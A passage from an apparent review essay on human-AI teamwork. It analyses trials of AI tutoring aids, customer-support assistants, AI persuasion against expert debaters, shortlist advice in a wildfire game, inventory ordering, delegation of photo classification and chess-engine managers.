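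The main outcome was the exit ticket, a short test that students take without help at the end of a session and must pass to move on to the next topic. Students passed it in 66% of sessions when their tutor had access and 62% when the tutor didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 7 percentage points.

Students of lower-rated tutors gained the most, with a pass rate of 65% compared with 56%. For students of less experienced tutors, the rates were 68% and 61%. The trial's evidence that weaker tutors gain more from expert suggestions is less firm than these figures suggest, although the idea is plausible. In the supplementary analysis, the gain was about 6 points larger for the lowest-rated third of tutors than for the highest-rated third, but the standard error was 3.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

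The 2024 version of *Tutor CoPilot* reported larger samples of 900 tutors and 1,800 students. These were roughly the numbers of tutors initially assigned to the two groups and students the school district had identified for the study. The 2025 version counts only those who took part in at least one relevant session. Both versions analyze the same 4,136 sessions, so the main result did not change.

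Tutors with access used the tool in only 599 of their 2,014 sessions, or about 30%, but clicked on it about ten times in each of those sessions. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it raised the pass rate by 14 points. They in effect divide the average gain of 4 points by the share of sessions in which tutors used the tool, which assumes that access made no difference in the other 70%. But tutors with access had also studied examples of expert replies and practiced with the tool in pairs. If this made them teach better even when they didn't use the tool, the true effect of using it is smaller than 14 points.

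The tool also changed how tutors taught. Wang and colleagues trained software to recognize seven teaching moves and applied it to about 241,000 messages from tutors. Tutors with access to the tool had about 10% higher odds of asking students to explain their thinking and about 10% lower odds of giving generic encouragement. The lowest-rated third of tutors asked for more explanations, while the highest-rated third asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

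These shifts were small in absolute terms. Requests to explain made up about 3% of messages, so a 10% increase means about three more per 1,000 messages. At nearly 60 tutor messages a session, that is about one extra request every six sessions. This alone seems unlikely to have raised the pass rate by 4 points. The suggestions may also have made explanations clearer, which tutors praised in interviews but a count of teaching moves would not capture.

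The trial found no detectable effect on students' ratings of their tutors or on end-of-year math scores. Most students had few sessions with a tutor who had the tool, so a large effect on yearly scores was unlikely. Wang and colleagues estimate that a full year of access might raise those scores by 0.024 standard deviations, and that confirming such a small gain would take about 16,000 students. The AI cost only about $20 per tutor per year, according to J-PAL's summary, *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*.

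### Why the trial doesn't isolate the choice of strategy

The trial randomized access to the whole tool, including the wording of the suggestions, the list of strategies and the training, so it does not show whether letting tutors choose among teaching strategies helped. Students might have gained just as much, or less, if their tutors had received a single good suggestion with no list to choose from. Wang and colleagues say they measured the effect of offering the tool, not of using particular strategies.

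The usage records can't settle this either, because they don't distinguish a click that opened the tool from one that selected a new strategy. Even with better records, comparing sessions by strategy could mislead. For example, tutors might simplify the question mainly for struggling students, who would probably fail more exit tickets than others even if simplifying had helped them. To isolate the effect of the choice, researchers would have to randomize it, for instance by letting a random subset of tutors choose among strategies while the software chose for the rest.

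The trial also had no AI-alone arm, so it shows augmentation but can't test complementarity. In the group's earlier work, teachers rated the model's replies higher than those FEV's tutors had sent. This suggests the AI might be a strong tutor on its own, but a rating of one reply only evaluates a single decision, and an AI that writes excellent individual messages could still bore or confuse a child over half an hour. Tutors also reported having to simplify some suggestions that were "too smart" for the student's grade.

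### Supervising an AI tutor

FEV Tutor had gone out of business by January 2025, but J-PAL reports that the British math platform Eedi adapted the idea. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial on Eedi in which LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini adapted for teaching, drafted every message. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each draft before the student saw it. Tutors using Tutor CoPilot, by contrast, wrote their own messages and asked for help when they wanted it.

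The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools, with 17 qualified teachers as tutors. When students answered a question wrongly, 91 of them always got a prewritten hint about their mistake, while the other 74 got a live chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat either to a tutor writing alone or to a tutor checking messages written by LearnLM, an AI model, so the trial also compares the same group of tutors working in both ways.

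| Share of students who succeeded | Prewritten hint | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat were clearly better than the hints at helping students correct their mistakes. Their success rates were similar, but both were above 90%, which left little room for a difference. The next topic was a harder test because students had to answer a new question without help. Supervised LearnLM led by 5.5 points on that test, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4 (given the model's assumptions, the true difference has a 95% probability of being in this range). The estimated probability that supervised LearnLM was better is 93.6%. This result is promising for such a small trial and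 makes augmentation likely, but does not establish it.

Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and made only tiny edits, such as deleting an emoji, to another 2%. A later review found five factual errors and no harmful content. LearnLM's task was easier than that of a medical chatbot consulted by the public, because the platform supplied the question, the student's wrong answer and the likely misunderstanding.

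Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, at 44%. LearnLM kept asking probing questions after students had lost patience, including students who had already found the answer and wanted to move on. Another 20% of edits changed the tone, for example by greeting a student the tutor had helped before. The tutors contributed mainly by judging when a sound teaching method had stopped working for a particular student.

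The high approval rate doesn't show that LearnLM could have done nearly as well alone. If each chat contained ten drafts and tutors changed 25.6% of drafts at random, only about 5% of chats would have no edits (0.744^10). Edits probably cluster in difficult conversations, so the real share of unedited chats may be higher, but those conversations may also be where a human matters most. If nobody had stepped in, a frustrated student might have quit, and LearnLM would never have written the later drafts that tutors approved. The trial had no unsupervised AI arm, and the prewritten hints are no substitute for one because they can't respond to the student.

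Supervision may also let one tutor help more students. When asked about LearnLM's most useful feature, 82% of the tutors chose support for several students at once. The trial couldn't measure this properly, because tutors switched between supervising and writing alone during the same class. If supervision saves time, it could be worthwhile even without better learning. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned new ways of teaching from the drafts. If they used those methods when writing alone, the trial may have understated LearnLM's benefit.

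### Customer support: who gains and who loses

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. A 2023 version of the study put the average productivity gain at 14% and the gain among novice and low-skilled agents at 34%.

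*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found a similar pattern and examined the chats more closely. It followed 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job who handled complaints about orders. For four weeks in early 2024, about half had an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the problem and a solution at the start of each chat. Agents could send the text with one click, edit it or ignore it. They used it in about a fifth of chats.

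Access to the assistant cut the time to identify the customer's problem by 8.2%, or about three seconds, and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Average customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, and 38% did. The assistant seems to have made the conversations slightly more pleasant without solving more problems.

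Agents with low ratings before the trial gained the most. For the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back. These top agents had been in the job for at most a year, so they were the best of the newcomers, not veterans. Over-reliance on the suggestions probably doesn't explain the decline, because top agents used them less than others did and were more skeptical of them.

Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how these agents divided their attention. An agent typically handled two or three chats at once. When top performers used the assistant, they spent longer in other chats before returning to the first customer, and they replied more slowly later in the conversation. A quick suggestion at the start may have freed them to switch to another chat, leaving the first customer waiting. The evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. If it is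 correct, a test on one customer at a time would miss the problem, because an agent handling several chats could lose track of a conversation even if each suggestion was good.

Neither support study measured how well the AI performed alone. Alibaba's customers spoke to a chatbot first, but agents saw only the customers whose problems it had failed to resolve, so comparing the chatbot's success rate with the agents' would be unfair to the agents.

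### When the AI argues alone

Researchers have compared humans and AI directly in persuasion, where each can hold the whole conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in agreement compared with people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

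The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best-performing experts. The AI systems were leading models from several companies and were told to persuade by providing information.

| Human persuaders | How the researchers found them | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
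| 19 professional canvassers | A British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better in major competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI outperformed the debaters, even though they had helped choose the policy issues and had done about eight hours of paid research. Across the first two experiments, no individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

In the fourth experiment, an AI competed to raise money for Save the Children against canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to fundraise for the charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence, so the AI's advantage extended to a decision involving real money, though the sums were small.

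The effects on attitudes had faded when the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The second experiment tried to close the gap in two ways. The first way was coaching, for which 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions, and review their old conversations and how far each had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have written.

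The debaters then argued again without AI help, so the coaching was a form of training, unlike Tutor CoPilot, which helps during the lesson. The debaters' messages were 19% longer and contained about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The other approach held the AI to human limits. The researchers made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply and told it to write about as much as a debater. Models don't follow word limits exactly, so the researchers adjusted the target each day. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first half of the conversations and the goal was 51, they would set the target for the second half at 42.

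| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 0 |

(The debaters' 6.0 points compares them with the AI in the first experiment only. The 4.6 in the earlier table comes from an analysis that pooled three experiments.)

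The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, to within about 1.7 points. The AI's lead therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available, not from better use of each word. Based on average message length and number of turns, the unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, the restricted AI about 350, and a coached debater about 280.

The restriction made the AI's replies both slower and shorter, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Length probably mattered more, because the word limit cut each message by four-fifths, while the delay had little effect on the number of messages (6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the unrestricted AI). But slower replies may have given people more time to think of objections.

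Hackenburg and colleagues argue that saying more persuades people because it includes more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. In the first two experiments, the groups that made more claims were generally more persuasive. When the researchers restricted the AI, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell further than their ratings of how enjoyable it was or how well it understood them.

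The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The reported increase from coaching implies that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive, so something else must also have made the debaters persuasive. Accuracy doesn't seem to explain it, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and people could rarely tell them apart.

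The setting may have exaggerated the AI's speed advantage. Human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting, whereas a real campaigner could paste in prepared arguments. The participants were also strangers paid to take part in a long text chat, and a friend or a trusted doctor might persuade them in ways these debaters couldn't.

### Persuasion has both baselines but no team

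These experiments measured humans alone and AI alone on the same task, which the tutoring and support trials did not. But no human persuader had an AI's help during the conversation, so there is no team score or complementarity ratio. A human-AI team would have to beat the unrestricted AI, not the restricted version, because an AI working alone doesn't need to wait 92 seconds.

That would be hard if a person had to approve every message. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading a 294-word draft would take over a minute, so supervision would slow the AI nearly to a human debater's pace. Shortening the drafts would save time, but it would also reduce the volume that seems to give the AI its lead. Speed caused a different problem in the cooking experiment, where the AI had to coordinate with a slower partner. In a text debate, the other person can read at their own pace,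 and a fast AI doesn't have to wait for a teammate.

More text would not necessarily help a tutor in the same way. The tutors supervising LearnLM often had to cut its questioning short, and a student needs to do some of the thinking. Even in persuasion, a higher score isn't always better. A human who deleted false claims from an AI's messages might make the team less persuasive but more honest, and measuring the change in agreement would capture only the loss of persuasiveness.

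## Wildfire and inventory games: choosing the next action with AI help

The tutors and support agents in the live-conversation trials could ignore the AI's suggestions. In a stricter method, the AI rules out the actions it rates worst, and the person must choose among the rest. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a firefighting game. People who chose from the AI's shortlist did much better than people who played freely, and slightly better than the AI alone. An experiment on ordering stock for a shop also found complementarity, with advice that people could ignore. Both games involve a sequence of decisions but pause until the player acts, so the results may not carry over to real-time tasks.

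### How the AI narrows the choice

The wildfire game takes place on a map of 100 squares, some of them on fire. Each turn, the player puts out one burning square. Each remaining burning square may then ignite its neighbors, with a probability that rises from 10% for a neighbor with one tree to 90% for a neighbor with nine. A fire that nobody puts out dies after three turns, and burnt squares never recover. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy squares left.

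The AI is a neural network that learned by playing 150,000 simulated games without people. Each turn, the system does the following:

1. The AI scores every burning square according to how well the rest of the game should go if the player puts out that one.
2. The system rescales the scores so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
3. It keeps the best option and any other whose score is within a fixed margin of it.
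4. It fades out the other burning squares on the screen, and the player must choose one that remains.

The margin sets how much freedom the player has. Suppose four squares, A, B, C and D, are burning. The AI predicts that the fire will destroy 20 more squares if the player puts out A, 21 if they put out B, 24 if they put out C and 40 if they put out D.

| Burning square | Expected losses | Rescaled score | Margin 0 | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.25 | Margin 1 |
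|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.00 | Available | Available | Available | Available |
| B | 21 | 0.95 | – | Available | Available | Available |
| C | 24 | 0.80 | – | – | Available | Available |
| D | 40 | 0.00 | – | – | – | Available |

At a margin of 0, the player can only carry out the AI's choice, and at 1 they can choose any action. At 0.1, they choose between A and B. This prevents the serious mistake of choosing D, but it also rules out C, even if the AI has underrated it.

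The real system also adds a tiny random amount to every score except the best. At a margin of 0.04, for example, B falls just short, but the random amount would put it on the list about a third of the time. As a result, players' freedom increases gradually, on average, as the margin grows.

Players don't have to decide when to trust the AI, because they can't choose options it has ruled out. The method resembles showing people a model's top two answers to a single question, except that each choice also affects the next shortlist.

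### Searching for the best margin

If the margin is too small, the person adds nothing, and if it is too large, they can make bad mistakes. Straitouri and colleagues treat finding the right size as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler facing a row of these machines has to play them to learn which pays best. Here, each margin corresponds to a machine, and the result of a whole game played with that margin corresponds to the payout.

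There are infinitely many margins between 0 and 1, but similar margins should give similar results, so the algorithm can try a few and zoom in:

1. It divides the range into two halves and collects the results of several games at the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75.
2. It discards a half if its average result is far below the best one.
3. It splits whatever is left in two, collects more games at each new midpoint and repeats the process until it has used up its budget of games.

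If 0.75 does much worse than 0.25, the algorithm drops the upper half and tries 0.125 and 0.375. At first it drops an interval only if the gap is large, because the average of a few games is unreliable. Each round, it halves the remaining intervals and lowers the gap needed to drop one. In the researchers' test, it also quadrupled the number of games per midpoint each round.

This method judges a margin only by how whole games turn out, so it doesn't have to work out which move saved the forest. Margins of 0 and 1 are among the candidates, so the best margin should do at least as well on average as the AI alone or the person alone. Peng and colleagues' theorem rules out such a guarantee for most fixed rules that combine two partners' probabilities, but this method learns from outcomes which margin works.

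This protection applies only once someone has found a good margin, which can take many games. Straitouri and colleagues fixed the margins before their experiment and tried the algorithm on the recorded results afterward. It found better margins than a search that divided the same number of games evenly among 100 intervals. One run was allowed 30,000 games, which is easy for a computer that can reuse recorded results but would be impractical for a fire service learning from real fires.

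### What 16,000 wildfire games showed

In the experiment, 1,600 participants recruited online played ten games each. They played 400 games in total at each margin tested. Most of the margins were between 0 and 0.3, where simulations had suggested the best one would be.

People did best with margins of about 0.08 to 0.12, losing 29.65% fewer squares to fire than people playing freely and 2.31% fewer than the AI. If people playing freely lost 50 of the 100 squares, the AI would lose about 36.0 and people with the shortlist about 35.2. The AI would therefore save about 14 squares, and the human contribution would save less than one more. With the losses inverted, the complementarity ratio is about 1.02.

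That contribution depended on limiting players' choices. With a margin near 0, players could do little except follow the AI. At several small margins they did better than the AI alone, but with complete freedom they did far worse. Players seem to have helped when choosing among options that the AI rated almost equally, but made results worse when they could also choose options it rated much lower.

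The lead over the AI is statistically significant (p = 0.01) but may be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers picked the best margins using the same games they used to measure the lead. The best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. Luck alone is a less likely explanation because more than one margin beat the AI.

It is less clear why people could improve on the AI's choices. They probably used the same information as the AI, but differently. The mathematical model behind the system allows for the person to see things that the AI can't, but in the game the AI received the state of the map, and the study mentions nothing that only the players could see. The AI's scores are only estimates, so when two squares score almost the same, a person who looks at where the trees are thickest may choose better.

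A simple program might be able to do this too. The researchers built programs that imitated human players and used them to plan the experiment, but did not report whether those programs also beat the AI when choosing from the same shortlists.

Outside the game, people with extra information might add more than 2%, but the shortlist could stop them from using it. For example, a fire chief may know that a village hasn't been evacuated. If the AI lacks this information and leaves the fire nearest the village off the list, the chief can't choose that fire. An override button would solve this problem, but the chief would again have to decide when to trust the AI.

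The fire in this game spreads only after the player has chosen, and the published rules include no time limit. In a real-time version, a shortlist could save time by giving people fewer places to look, or waste it if they spent several seconds comparing two squares that were almost equally good. The system needs a list of separate actions, so it would have to change before it could help someone steer an aircraft or a cursor.

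Another open question is how people play after the help ends. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players, 36 of them titled masters. At critical moments, an AI either showed them the best move or told them only that the moment was important. Players who saw the best move decided quickly but struggled once they no longer had guidance. A shortlist leaves more of the thinking to the player than a single recommended move, but the wildfire study did not examine whether this helped people learn.

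### A formula, a language model and a person

In the wildfire game, the AI limited what people could do. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* describes an experiment in which people saw advice from two very different kinds of software and could then order any amount they liked. Players ran a shop that sold one product, and in each period they decided how many units to order without knowing how many customers would come. They earned money on each sale and paid to store unsold stock. The game waited for each order, although some participants ran out of class time before finishing all their games.

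The older kind of software is a formula from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organizations efficiently. It sets a target for the total stock in the shop and on the way, then orders enough to reach that target, up to a limit. If a shop sells about 100 pairs of trousers a week and deliveries take a week, the target might be 230 pairs, enough for two weeks of average sales plus a reserve of 30. When the shop has 60 pairs and another 100 are on the way, the formula orders 70. If those 100 pairs have been lost in transit, it still orders 70, because it can't detect the loss and counts them as on the way.

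A language model can detect that a delivery is overdue. It can also use the product description and the date to predict that swimwear will sell better in spring. But it sometimes infers patterns that aren't there. In one simulated case where average demand stayed at about 100, the model treated a single period of 145 as a sign that demand had risen and forecast 145 to 150 for the next. Actual demand in the next two periods was 115 and 89.

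Combining the formula with a language model helped even without a person. Over 1,320 test cases, the formula scored 0.445, the language model Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494, and Gemini with the formula's recommendations scored 0.538. A score of 1 would mean selling to every customer with no leftover stock. But GPT-5 Mini scored about 0.46 with or without the formula, apparently because it tended to not use the formula's recommendations.

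Sixty-nine people then took part in the classroom experiment. Each played three assigned products: one with advice from the formula, one with advice from both the formula and the language model, and one in which the model placed the orders and the person gave it written guidance every four periods. The researchers also ran the software on the same products without people.

| Who placed the orders | Average score |
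|---|---|
| Formula | 0.376 |
| Person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model advised by the formula, with occasional human guidance | 0.464 |
| Person advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |

The best arrangement had the formula advise the language model and the person make the final decision. It scored 0.5338, about 10% above the better baseline's 0.4842, and the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). The baseline score is slightly above the language model's overall average because the researchers picked the better baseline separately for each product. The "human alone" baseline already includes the formula's advice.

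People contributed more when they controlled every order than when they gave occasional guidance. A stronger model or more frequent guidance could change this result.

### Who gained from the advice

The average score can rise even if no one does better with the language model than they could have by working alone or leaving the task to it. Suppose the model scores 50 on its own and two people score 40 and 60 on their own, which also averages 50. The weaker player follows the model and gets 50, while the stronger one ignores it and gets 60. The team average is 55, a ratio of 1.10, even though each player has only matched the better of their two options.

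To check for this, the researchers compared each person's score with the better of what that person would have scored without the language model and what the software scored alone. Nobody played the same product both with and without the language model, so they couldn't make this comparison for any individual, but they could estimate the average from separate groups.

| Product | When orders arrived | Average individual gain (95% confidence interval) | Minimum share of people who gained |
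|---|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | Same period | 0.048 (0.004 to 0.091) | 60.5% |
| Blazer | One period later | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.009) | 30.2% |
| Trousers | One period later, but a quarter never arrived | 0.022 (−0.034 to 0.074) | 35.9% |

Only the swimwear result is clearly positive. The average over the three products is about 0.019, well under half of the 0.0496 difference between 0.5338 and 0.4842. Much of the 10% gain could therefore reflect different people relying on whichever source was better for them. On the blazer, about 70% of people without the language model scored no higher than the software.

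The last column comes from a theorem about the two groups' scores. Suppose 70% of people would score 0.5 or less using the better of their two options, but only 30% score 0.5 or less when they work with the AI. Then at least 40% of people must have gained, because at least that many moved from 0.5 or less to above 0.5. The method uses the score at which this gap is largest.

These minimum shares are less certain than they look. Each group had only about 20 people, and two groups that small will usually show a gap somewhere even if the AI makes no difference. The confidence intervals are also wide, from 36% to 80.5% for swimwear and from 12% to 58% for the blazer. The theorem also gives no information about how many people did worse.

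The orders suggest how people helped. People departed from the language model's advice most after sudden jumps in demand. With the blazer, they ordered less than it recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. With the trousers, they ordered more in the later periods, when the model sometimes followed the formula in counting lost deliveries as stock on its way. The model could also reason about jumps in demand, seasons and lost deliveries, but not always at the same moments as the person, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

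### Blaming the wrong adviser

A lost delivery does no harm until the shelf is empty, and by then the player may have placed several more orders. Such delays make it hard to learn from mistakes. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm that extracts best practices from records of past decisions and turns them into short tips. Workers might learn a good strategy faster from these tips than by working out which of their own decisions worked.

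When a person has several AI advisers and gets a bad result, they also have to work out whose advice to change. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this in a naval battle game, analyzing six games from each of 26 people. Each game lasted up to seven minutes. Once a minute, the player decided how many of their five aircraft to send to defend their own aircraft carrier and how many to send against the enemy's. One AI gave advice on defense and another on attack, and each saw only its own part of the battle.

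This was a real-time task. Players had 30 seconds for each decision, and the battle continued while they were thinking.

Each aircraft could fly for only two minutes, so a player who launched them all at once had none left for later. Players tended to score higher when they sent out defenders late and a few at a time, but the defense adviser favored sending several as soon as the enemy appeared. The timing of attacks mattered less. A player who lost after seven rounds had made up to 14 choices about defense and attack, and couldn't tell from the final score which ones had caused the loss. Players could watch the score change during the battle, but damage at one moment could result from a launch two minutes earlier.

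Players who attacked early and had a bad game often attacked later in the next one, while those who had a good game mostly kept the same timing. Heavy losses also tended to make players' overall strategy more cautious, although the most successful timing was riskier than the defense adviser recommended. Parakh and Feigh conclude that people blamed the wrong decisions. Players may have assumed they lost because they had too few aircraft left for defense, and so held back their attack instead of changing how they used their defenders.

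The evidence for misplaced blame is suggestive at best. The main analysis of attack timing included only pairs of games in which the player's overall strategy stayed the same, so it can't show that people preferred changing their attack to changing their defense. A second analysis allowed some changes in defense and found a similar pattern in attack timing. However, players who had sent out their defenders immediately and all together often changed strategy after a bad game. The difficulty also varied from game to game, so some changes may have been reactions to a stronger or weaker enemy.

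The researchers asked players after each game whether either adviser had given a completely wrong suggestion. Those answers could show more directly whom people blamed, but the paper doesn't analyze them. It also doesn't report scores for people without advisers or for the AI advisers alone, so it can't test complementarity.

Parakh and Feigh suggest showing players how much each decision contributed to the result. In a game that pauses until the player acts, such as the inventory game, a player could study this before placing the next order. In the naval game, it would probably be more useful after the battle, because a player with 30 seconds to decide has little time to review the last few minutes.

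## When a person's choice among AI strategies improves the outcome

In the wildfire and inventory games, people chose the next action. A person can also choose the AI strategy, meaning the way of acting that an AI will carry out or propose, and leave the individual actions to the AI. This kind of strategy selection covers four different choices:

| What the person chooses | Example |
|---|---|
| Which AI to use | Drafting two AI partners for a quiz team |
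| How the AI behaves | Telling a cooking partner to concentrate on deliveries |
| When the AI acts | Switching a robot from joystick control to automatic driving |
| What form the help takes | Asking for an explanation without a recommendation |

Someone who knows which AI is best may still be bad at judging when it should act, so evidence about one of these choices may not apply to the others. Few studies isolate the effect of choosing. Tutor CoPilot let tutors choose among teaching moves, for example, but the researchers randomized access to the whole tool, so the results don't show how much the choice helped.

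### How good the chooser has to be

Choosing helps only if the best strategy varies from one situation to the next and the person can tell which situation they are in. A simple model, invented for illustration and not taken from any study, shows roughly how reliably they need to tell. Suppose strategy A is better by *a* points in a share *p* of situations, and strategy B is better by *b* points in the rest. The person picks the better strategy with probability *q*, and each choice subtracts *c* points for effort or lost time.

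Compared with using the worse strategy in every situation, always using A gains pa points on average, and choosing gains q(pa + (1 − p)b) − c. Choosing therefore beats always using A when:

q > (pa + c) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The table shows what this means when a and b are both 10.

| Share of situations in which A is better (p) | Cost of choosing (c) | Gain from always using A | Gain from perfect choices | Success rate needed |
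|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Over 50% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 7 | 10 | Over 70% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 9 | Over 80% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 9.5 | 10 | Over 95% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 9.5 | 9 | Impossible |

If AI strategy A is better than strategy B 70% of the time, always using A is the right choice 70% of the time. A person choosing between them case by case has to do better than that, and by a wider margin if choosing takes effort. When one strategy is nearly always better, the effort of choosing can outweigh the benefit even for someone who always chooses correctly.

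The formula compares letting a person choose between A and B with always using A, so A should be whichever strategy does better overall. It also assumes that people recognize the situations that favor A as well as they recognize those that favor B. If A and B are two AIs, complementarity also requires that the person choosing between them do better than the person working alone.

### Delegation and self-knowledge

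The simplest version of this choice is whether to do a task oneself or leave it to the AI. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues studied this in 2018 with 449 people recruited online (*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*). Each person classified 100 photographs by picking one of ten labels, and earned 5 cents for every right answer. One group could delegate any photograph to an image-recognition AI, knowing its overall accuracy but not seeing its answers.

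The researchers also tried the reverse arrangement, in which the AI classified a photograph itself if its confidence score was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise passed it to a person. They calculated the results afterward from the answers of people who had classified every photograph themselves.

| Who classified the photographs | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
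| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People, who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI, which could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Whichever was right, if either was | 89.9% |

The complementarity ratio was 1.13 when the AI delegated and 0.96 when people did. When the AI delegated, only 3 of the 146 human-AI pairs scored below the AI alone.

The averages imply that out of 100 photographs, only the AI was right on about 18 and only the person was right on about 13. Under the selection model, people needed to make the right choice about delegating on only about 59% of these 31 photographs to match the AI. If the people who could delegate were as good at classifying as those who worked alone, they made the right choice on about 49%. The AI's rule gave the right choice on about 91%.

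Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 453 people, to find out why. Everyone rated how certain they were about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group got no advice on delegating, a second learned a rule (delegate any photograph rated below 4), and software applied the rule automatically for a third. The share of photographs delegated rose from 13% without advice to about 34% in the other two groups. Accuracy rose much less, from 74.8% to 76.7% with the rule explained and 77.5% with it enforced, about the same as the AI alone.

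People were therefore willing to use the AI, but they often delegated the wrong photographs. On the 59 easier photographs, people felt surer about the ones that more people got right, but on the 41 harder ones, their certainty had no detectable relation to difficulty. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked metaknowledge, or knowledge of what they know. People did have some, since they correctly classified 43% of the photographs they kept at the lowest certainty and 87% at the highest, but it was least reliable on the difficult photographs, where good delegation matters most.

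In a third experiment with 289 people, telling participants the right answer after each photograph did not help. Those who got this feedback scored 54.4% and delegated 12.4% of the photographs, compared with 53.4% and 12.0% for those who didn't. The reanalysis of earlier experiments had linked outcome feedback to better teamwork, so this result is a reason for caution about that link. But the experiment isn't a strong test, because accuracy was far lower than in 2018 and participants had little practice at choosing when to delegate. At least half of those in each group delegated no more than one photograph in 100.

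### Managing two chess engines

Each photograph calls for a single decision, but in chess the value of a move depends on who plays the moves that follow. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) simulated a team of two chess programs, Maia and Leela. Maia learned from human games and plays like a strong amateur, while Leela learned by playing against itself. When they disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, picked one of the two moves.

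The team played 1,000 games against another engine. A win counted as 1 and a draw as half.

| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Expert manager looking one move ahead | 0.478 |
| Expert manager, best result with deeper search | 0.501 |
| Manager trained on the team's own games | 0.544 |
| Manager that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.799 |

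The expert manager was a strong chess engine that judged the two suggested moves on their merits. At its deepest search, it would have scored 0.942 playing alone, but the team scored no more than 0.501 with it as manager. It rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, although Maia and Leela had to play the follow-up moves. A sacrifice that works for a strong engine may be the wrong choice for a team that can't find the moves needed to follow it up.

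The trained manager chose which team member's move to play based on the board position, without access to the suggested moves. It was trained on how games turned out after each member had moved. It raised the team's score to 1.36 times Maia's. The manager that could simulate the rest of the game had access to the opponent's future replies, so its score of 0.799 shows how much room there was for better choices, but not what a manager without that information could achieve.

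When the researchers replaced Leela with stronger versions, the gains shrank. Both managers still outperformed the better program when the gap between the two programs was smallest. Neither did when the gap was larger, although the simulating manager still found many useful contributions from Maia. This fits the selection model, because when one partner is nearly always better, the manager has to spot the few exceptions without making many mistakes elsewhere.

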